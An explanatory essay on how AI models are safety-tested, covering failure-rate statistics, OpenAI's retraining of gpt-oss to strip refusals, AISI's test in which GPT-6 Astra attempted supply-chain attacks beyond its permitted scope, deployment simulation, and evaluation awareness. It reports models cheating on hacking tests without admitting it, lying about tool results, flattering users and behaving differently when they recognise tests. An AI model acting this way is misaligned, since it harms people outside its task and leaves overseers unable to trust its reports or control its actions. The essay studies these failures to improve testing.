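At 100 messages, the measured failure rate is below the 0.5% limit, but three failures in 1,000 could easily come from a model whose true rate is above the limit, so the tester can vouch for the model only up to 50 messages. If the developer expects few conversations to pass 30 messages, the safety margin runs from 30 to 50 messages, not from 30 to 100.

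More trials at 100 messages might extend the margin, and about 4,000 conversations would be enough if failures continued at the same rate. More trials at 150 would waste money, since the model has plainly failed there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has released a tool that automates this choice by running more trials only where the estimate is still uncertain.

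Failures can be hard to count, especially when the model is carrying out a long task on a computer. In a test of hacking ability, a model may appear to break into a target when it has actually exploited a flaw in the test. Every model that AISI checked for this kind of cheating attempted it, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did, because relying on the final score alone can give the wrong failure rate.

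### How many trials are enough?

The 0.3% in the first two rows of the table comes from the rule of three. If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n**

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. If users put the model in the same situation a million times a day, a 0.1% rate means 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the tester needs roughly 4,700 runs to support the same 0.1% bound.

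Testers can afford to run thousands of short conversations, but not thousands of long tasks. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost around half a million dollars. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

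The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each five times without a failure. If the model tends to respond the same way each time to the same scenario, the repeats add little, and in the extreme case she has only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, instead of the 0.6% that 500 independent trials would give.

Even if the runs are perfectly independent, the rule covers only the condition tested. In the invented example, the model never failed at 20 messages, and no number of further runs at that length would have revealed the 18% failure rate at 150 messages.

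### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Developers traditionally test a machine-learning model on examples held back from its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that these tests can miss large differences between models. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on the held-back examples. The process returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, even though they can behave very differently in use.

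D'Amour and colleagues changed details that ought not to matter, such as the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting point in training. The resulting models scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records. The differences suggest that the models had learned different ways to get the same ordinary score, since a stress test that was simply too hard would have lowered every model's performance by a similar amount.

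Following earlier work, D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as an attempt to falsify an explicit "contract" about how a model should behave. They describe three kinds of test. A tester can compare results across groups, such as patients with different skin types. She can change the whole set of inputs, for instance by adding noise to every image. Or she can alter one input at a time and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

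The paper predates ChatGPT and studies much narrower systems, but it implies a problem for frontier developers, who often run safety tests on a nearly finished version of a model while training continues. Matching benchmark scores are only weak evidence that the final version would also get the same stress-test results.

### Medical questions without the pictures

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high score on a medical exam means that a model can read an X-ray, as it seems to imply. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with one or more medical images, removed the images, and gave the questions to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

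When the images were removed from 743 questions in the NEJM benchmark, GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68%. On 1,141 questions from the JAMA benchmark, it fell only from 87% to 83%. Answering without the image isn't necessarily a failure, because a good doctor could answer some of the questions from the description alone. Gu and colleagues therefore picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

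The older GPT-4o scored 3% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which would have been the right thing to do in a clinic. A tester who counted every unanswered question as a failure would have ranked the most cautious model last.

Gu and colleagues then replaced between one and four of the wrong options in each question with irrelevant ones taken from other questions. This gives a response curve with five levels. GPT-5's failure rates were:

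| Wrong options replaced | Failure rate without the image | Failure rate with the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 34% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% |
| 3 | 76% | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 9% |

Without the image, GPT-5's failure rate rises steadily, by about 4.4 points for each answer option replaced with an irrelevant one, until it does no better than chance. It had apparently been using clues in the original set of options. With the image, the same change makes the questions easier because the irrelevant options are easier to rule out.

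Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7 points when the answer options were shuffled without the image, which the paper takes as a sign that the model relied on their order. But its accuracy rose by 4.6 points when they were shuffled with the image, which the paper attributes largely to chance. On 175 questions, those changes amount to ten and eight answers. If chance can explain a change of eight answers, it can probably explain a change of ten, although Gemini and OpenAI's o3 also did worse without the image after the shuffle.

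In the last of their stress tests, researchers swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%, though the researchers concede that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

These figures are evidence against the claim that a high score means GPT-5 can read the images. They don't estimate how many patients it would harm, because hospitals are unlikely to remove X-rays before asking for a diagnosis. More recent tests use stressors closer to what happens in a clinic. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, a 2026 paper, changed how cases were described. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max remained equally good at recognizing which problem was more urgent. But in 5 of 40 cases that introduced a contradiction, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct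 judgement.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning anybody can download and retrain it. A developer can't recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, and its refusals offer little protection because users can train them away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out before release how dangerous somebody else could make gpt-oss.

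Wallace and colleagues tested the claim that even a capable attacker could not retrain gpt-oss to reach what OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, a model with High capability gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and retrained gpt-oss using OpenAI's own training methods.

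The testers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser and specialist questions. The retrained model sometimes scored much higher than the release version, so testing only the release version would have missed some of what the model could do. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

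The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model rated below High, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. It improved slightly at best and remained behind o3. Neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Training could not help by removing refusals, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of its mistakes were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

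They also varied the number of attempts. If every attempt at a puzzle has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

A model with a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would have a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts. Some puzzles are much harder than others, so the share solved rises more slowly once the model has solved the easy ones. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They point out that someone searching published code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The estimate is an extrapolation, so it would miss any abrupt change beyond the measured range.

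According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before release whether attackers could retrain the model to reach High capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

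The decision to release gpt-oss seems defensible, but the safety margin was hard to measure. It depended largely on o3 being safe enough, and o3 had already matched the best team of virologists. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that better data or tools might have made gpt-oss more capable. Since the weights are public, an attacker can keep trying such improvements for years.

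They also raise a problem with comparing each release with existing open models. Each release in a series could add only a little to what is already available, but together they could reach a dangerous level.

### The simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

Unlike OpenAI's test, which concerned what people could do with a model, AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra concerned what the model might do without being asked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how, two months earlier, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target relies on.

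Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, simulated 100 scenarios generated by an AI system. In each one, a model had to solve a difficult security challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. The instructions listed which parts of the network it was allowed to attack, and these did not include the public internet. Other AI models simulated everything outside the model under test, so nobody could be harmed. Each scenario ran five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

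To see what the model itself would do, the testers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. In 29% of runs, Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is too large to be luck, even if the five runs of each scenario count as one.

The still older GPT-5.5 never got that far, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. If it had done 50 independent runs, for example, its true rate could still be as high as Sol's 6%, by the rule of three.

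Some models were still stuck on an earlier stage, such as creating a fake identity, when their turns ran out, so the percentages would probably have been higher in longer runs. But Souly and colleagues sorted the attacks into stages after seeing the results, which gave them some freedom to choose where each stage began and ended.

The testers also checked how sensitive Astra was to the wording of its instructions. They added a sentence to the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, saying that anything not listed was off limits. Astra took unsanctioned action against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs before the change and in 4 of 49 after it. That is a large effect for one sentence, though with so few runs the remaining failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

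In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person who replied "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. The failure rate therefore partly reflects the absence of a supervisor, which is realistic for only some uses of the model.

OpenAI had drawn lessons from a similar incident, in which its agents broke out of a security test in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and ran it without the safeguards it uses in production. The two organizations' tests ranked the models in opposite orders:

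| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6% | 29% |
| OpenAI: exceeded its permitted scope | 48% | 0% |

Both results could be right, because the scenarios and the definitions of failure differ. OpenAI has an interest in its new model looking better than the old one, but AISI's scenarios may happen to expose Astra's particular weaknesses. Neither percentage measures how well a model respects limits in general. Souly and colleagues also suspect that some of Astra's behaviour came from evaluation awareness, since a model that recognizes a simulation may act differently in it.

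### Finding a weakness is easier than ruling one out

A clean result in OpenAI's scenarios does not offset the attacks in AISI's, so averaging the two rows of the table would be misleading. A single genuine counterexample is enough to refute the claim that Astra stays within its permitted scope under pressure, and a clean test rules out only some of the possible counterexamples.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to Google DeepMind's own safeguards. If the company's testers manage to cause a harmless stand-in for real damage, the safeguards need strengthening. If the testers fail, that doesn't show outsiders would fail too, because outsiders may try much harder.

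Real attackers may put in more effort than testers can. One suggested way to make up for this is to give testers unfair advantages, such as exact knowledge of how the safeguards work or a weakened version to attack. Testers should also be independent of the people who built the safeguards, who are likely to overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked in design. If testers fail even then, the result is more reassuring, though nobody knows exactly how much extra effort by a real attacker these advantages make up for.

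Astra's hacking tests show why a failed attack is weak evidence of a model's limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In AISI's later test, the same model took over the hardened Zero Energy network in every run it completed. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. The targets were different, so Irregular may have been right about its own. But a developer that took its finding to mean that Astra couldn't break into well-defended networks would have been wrong by December.

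A successful attack can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network. It had no security staff to respond, some Windows protections were switched off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more directly than AISI had intended. The test shows that the models can break into that network under those conditions, but concluding that they could break into a particular company's network requires further argument.

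AISI based the supply-chain test on past incidents, and it concluded that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved problem (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Before July 2026, a tester might well not have thought to include such an attack, and running the existing scenarios more times would not have helped.

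### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the risk?

A critic could complain that these tests are rigged to produce alarming numbers. AISI switched off the classifiers, gave Astra tasks that earlier attempts had failed to complete, and provided nobody to answer its questions. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. Few users will create such conditions, so a headline like "Astra launches attacks 29% of the time" would be badly misleading.

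The critic is right about the headline, but the tests aren't meant to estimate ordinary risk. The 29% is f(x), the failure rate under one harsh condition, and the developer still needs p(x), how often that condition occurs. If one task in a million resembled AISI's scenarios, a 29% failure rate would mean about one attempted attack in every 3.4 million tasks, before subtracting any that the classifiers stopped.

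Worst-case tests are most useful when the model passes. If a well-funded attacker can't make gpt-oss dangerous, weaker ones presumably can't either, so OpenAI doesn't need to forecast how many well-funded attackers there are, which it would probably get wrong. But this argument only works if the test was close to the true worst case, and a government could spend far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

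When the model fails, the developer can strengthen the safeguards and test again, this time with all of them switched on, or restrict access so that the dangerous condition becomes rarer. If it wants to release the model anyway, it has to argue that the condition is already rare enough.

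## Do results obtained before release predict what happens after it?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and encouraged some of their bad ideas. The company's tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and it went ahead with the release.

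The trial involved real users, so its conditions were about as realistic as a developer can get. Its results caused no alarm because the trial recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. To predict how a model will behave in use, a developer needs to measure the relevant behavior in realistic conversations.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation tests a new model on realistic conversations without exposing any users to it. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a walking holiday and then to check the train times, and the current model replies with a timetable. To simulate the new model's release, OpenAI deletes that reply and everything after it, and has the new model answer instead. A grader, another AI model with written instructions, then checks whether the new model claims to have looked up times that it made up.

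Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's full procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent user messages, remove identifying information, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
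4. Fix the grader's instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

A random sample of real conversations contains each condition x about as often as users produce it, so the failure rate across the sample estimates the sum of p(x) × f(x) in the formula for expected harm. The developer doesn't have to list the conditions or guess their probabilities. But the method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and the developer still has to judge how severe each failure would be.

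The simulation replaces only one reply per conversation, and Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from replacing several in early experiments. Because the older model wrote all the earlier replies, the method could still underestimate a problem that builds up over a long conversation, such as flattery that grows as the user responds to it.

Williams and colleagues also drew their sample of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, corporate accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through OpenAI's coding product or its API. Someone planning a crime seems more likely than the average user to choose a temporary chat or refuse to share data, so the forecasts are probably more informative about ordinary misbehaviour than about deliberate misuse.

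### How accurate were the forecasts for GPT-5.4?

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and compared them with about 700,000 real conversations. The table shows six of the 20, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
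| Lying about the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.04-fold |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 | 1.2-fold |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5-fold |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21-fold |

The worst of the 20 forecasts was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. If GPT-5.4 wrote 100 million replies a day, the forecast would imply 1,700 cases a day, but the true figure would be about 35,000. The forecast for lying about tools correctly showed the rate roughly tripling.

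Most errors were much smaller than 21-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across its GPT-5-series forecasts. That is far smaller than the ninefold range in the hospital example, but the forecasts cover fairly common misbehaviour, not harm.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual method, which runs each new model on difficult prompts, real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI has these prompts only for disallowed content such as hate or violence. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation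 was right in all four cases and the difficult prompts were right in two.

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model gave a harmful answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the results could not show that a newer model was worse. In real use, extremist content became about five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The simulation had no such advantage when rates changed by less than 1.5-fold. In those 14 cases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly eight times and the difficult prompts did so nine times, both little better than chance.

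### Could OpenAI have assumed that nothing would change?

A developer could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Before they looked at the real results, Williams and colleagues registered this assumption as the main rival to their forecasts, along with a rule for scoring the two. If a forecast gives misbehaviour a probability p, and it turns up in K of N real replies, the score is:

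**−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N**

A lower score is better, because it means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so the simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts roughly cancelled out its good one for lying about tools, and its score for calculator hacking was enough to make the average worse.

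Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer to the true rate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 cases where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This split makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is, since an assumption of no change is bound to do badly when the change is large. The developer also doesn't know before release which group a case will fall into.

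Before release, a developer does know which rates the simulation predicts will change. The published figures contain eight forecasts of a change of at least 1.5-fold, measured against GPT-5.2's real rates. Five got the direction right. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, predicted a fall, and all three rates rose. With only eight cases, this could be bad luck, but a developer that relaxed its safeguards because of a forecast improvement would have been wrong in three cases out of seven.

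The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the real results. The March forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the release decision, did not significantly beat the no-change assumption or the difficult prompts. The April forecasts did beat the difficult prompts, but by less after the team corrected an error that had made the prompts look worse. Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat the corrected result as confirmation.

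I think the simulation is still worth running because it gave a clear warning about lying about tools, whereas assuming no change can never reveal that a model has become worse. But the results for GPT-5.4 don't justify much confidence in the simulation when it finds no problem.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than it does in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running the simulation again after release, this time with conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4 itself. The second simulation had the right conversations, so any difference between its result and the real rate had to come from the test environment. The difference between the two simulations came from the change in conversations:

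**forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ second simulation) × (second simulation ÷ real rate)**

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A change in conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error for calculator hacking, and the environment explains the remaining factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

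That is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict its users. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, released within a few months of each other. People may use a model with major new abilities quite differently, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work in that case. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than they did from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Using only the most recent conversations might help.

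This breakdown can't reveal errors in the graders. OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, so if they miss some kind of bad reply, they will miss it both times and the forecast will look accurate. For example, if OpenAI had simulated the GPT-4o update without a grader for flattery, neither its forecast nor its measurements after release would have shown any flattery.

The automated audit is meant to catch such gaps. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have discovered it before release. This is only one success, though, established in hindsight, and the misbehaviour was fairly common. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but it could be expected to find only misbehaviour that occurs at least once in about 35,000 replies. Some misbehaviour is visible only in the model's written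 reasoning, so the graders and the audit would miss it if future models stopped writing out their reasoning clearly.

Outside testers usually have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. But the team's WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right only 64% of the time.

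### Failures that are too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in every 10 million conversations. In a simulation of a million conversations, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%**

A simulation of about one million conversations would miss a mistake that occurs once in 10 million conversations about nine times out of ten. With 100 million conversations a day, that mistake would happen about ten times a day. By the rule of three, the developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement.

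Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. If all the catastrophic mistakes happen in the 0.1% of conversations that concern industrial chemicals, and the failure rate in those is one in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 of them would contain about ten failures. The developer would then multiply the measured rate by 0.1% to get the rate for all conversations. This is very efficient if the developer already knows which conversations are risky, but it does not help with mistakes that occur in other kinds of conversation.

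In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that no test had yet produced. A model that refuses once to give instructions for making a poison might still comply once if asked the same question 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular question produces the harmful behaviour the question's elicitation probability. They could often calculate it without asking thousands of times, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

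Some questions are far more dangerous than others, and the more questions people ask, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they use a few decades of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Jones and colleagues used the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score and assumed that, among the most dangerous questions, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions n:

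**score = −ln(−ln p)**

**ln(1/n) = a × score + b**

They measured p for a few hundred questions, took the ten with the highest scores, fitted the constants a and b to them, and extended the line to much larger values of n. If p is written as a power of ten, the formula means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Questions asked | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
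|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | 10^(−0.5), or about 1 in 3 |

A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no failures. If she instead measured each question's probability of causing a failure, she could predict that 100,000 questions would probably include one that causes a failure about a third of the time.

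Jones and colleagues asked several of Anthropic's Claude models questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how likely the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to predict 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been off by much more than that, though many of the probabilities were tiny.

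An estimate that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method, which fitted a line to the top ten scores, underestimated the worst question 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write full answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would draw out that information more than half the time.

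The method relies on two assumptions that may fail after release. Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution, but attackers break this assumption when they seek out the questions that work best. The method also assumes that the straight line continues at larger scales. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to samples about a thousand times larger than the original, and a popular model answers billions of questions. If some rare kind of question causes failures in a completely different way from the ten used to fit the line, failures will rise suddenly at a point the line doesn't predict.

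### Do models behave differently when they recognize a test?

A model may also fail to behave after release as it did in testing because it can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit remarks about being tested for good behaviour:

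| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions such a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, a software test | 100% | 0% |

Across all the traditional tests, the model classified between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

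These figures are good evidence that deployment simulation looks like real use to the model, but weaker evidence that traditional tests give the wrong answers. GPT-5.2 classified the conversations afterwards, when asked, which doesn't show that it had considered whether it was being tested while taking the test. Even a model that does notice a test may behave as it otherwise would.

The clues that models use to recognize tests may also be fairly easy to remove. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated the format of a prompt from its context and measured how well open models could still recognize tests. The best model's score on a common measure of accuracy fell to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Several models that had seemed good at spotting tests dropped to roughly the level of guessing. Frontier models are more capable than these and may well pick up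 subtler clues.

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. They usually do this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. FAR.AI's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an example from the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested and misbehaved more. This looks like strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized the tests.

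A newer experiment gives a reason to be careful with that conclusion. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the neurons most active when the open model QwQ-32B wrote about being tested. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary level almost eliminated such remarks. The model also refused fewer harmful requests, which again seems to suggest that awareness of being tested had been causing the refusals.

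But the model refused less often even in conversations where it wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway, and the remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. Feng and colleagues then found that many of the same neurons also directly make the model more likely to refuse. When they repeated the experiment but preserved this direct effect, about half of the lost refusals came back, while remarks about tests stayed rare. So roughly half of the apparent effect of awareness came from accidentally disrupting refusals. Unspoken awareness might explain some of the rest.

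The same problem could affect the Sonnet 4.5 result, because the researchers also changed internal patterns that may have more than one function. Awareness may still have had an effect there, but the problem makes the size of that effect hard to judge.

Other experiments in 2026 disagree about which way awareness pushes a model, and some found no effect:

- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered two models to suppress their awareness and found that neither showed more self-preservation. If the models had been hiding this tendency during tests, it should have increased. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned tests most often, in 43% of cases, but the researchers couldn't steer it.
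- *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied 55 safety prompts that were especially likely to make the open model Qwen3-32B mention a test. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the prompt as a test of its abilities than when it took it as a test of its limits.

The Qwen result means that awareness of being tested can make a model look worse in a stress test, as well as better. A model may answer a harmful request because it thinks the request is an exam question. Souly and colleagues suspected something similar when Astra attacked simulated targets. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse in real use than in the test.

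A model's own remarks don't reliably show whether it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' internal signs of test awareness with what the models wrote. The internal signs distinguished tests from real conversations reasonably well, but they hardly predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detectable remark about tests from its reasoning, a 7% difference in style remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65%. Because the researchers trained these models to behave differently in tests, the experiment shows that the difference can persist without the remarks, but not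 how often this happens in ordinary models.

Deployment simulation avoids much of the problem of evaluation awareness, but only for conditions that already occur in ordinary conversations. To learn what a model does when it finds an unguarded route out of a secure network, a tester has to construct that situation, which will probably look artificial. Evaluation awareness therefore casts the most doubt on tests of rare, dangerous conditions, where developers have the least real experience to check the results against.

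### When the test itself causes harm

Realistic tests become dangerous when the model can act. An AI agent that writes software may call hundreds of tools, change files and send messages over a network. If a developer tests a new model by replaying an agent's old tasks with real tools, it could delete the files or leak the data that the test was meant to protect.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff with GPT-5.5, the new model, while GPT-5.4 made up plausible results for GPT-5.5's commands. To check the realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulating model the original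 task record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

The result is impressive, but a different judge might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 misses in its own work. The original record is also less useful when the new model does something the old one never did, and that is when the developer most needs an accurate simulation.

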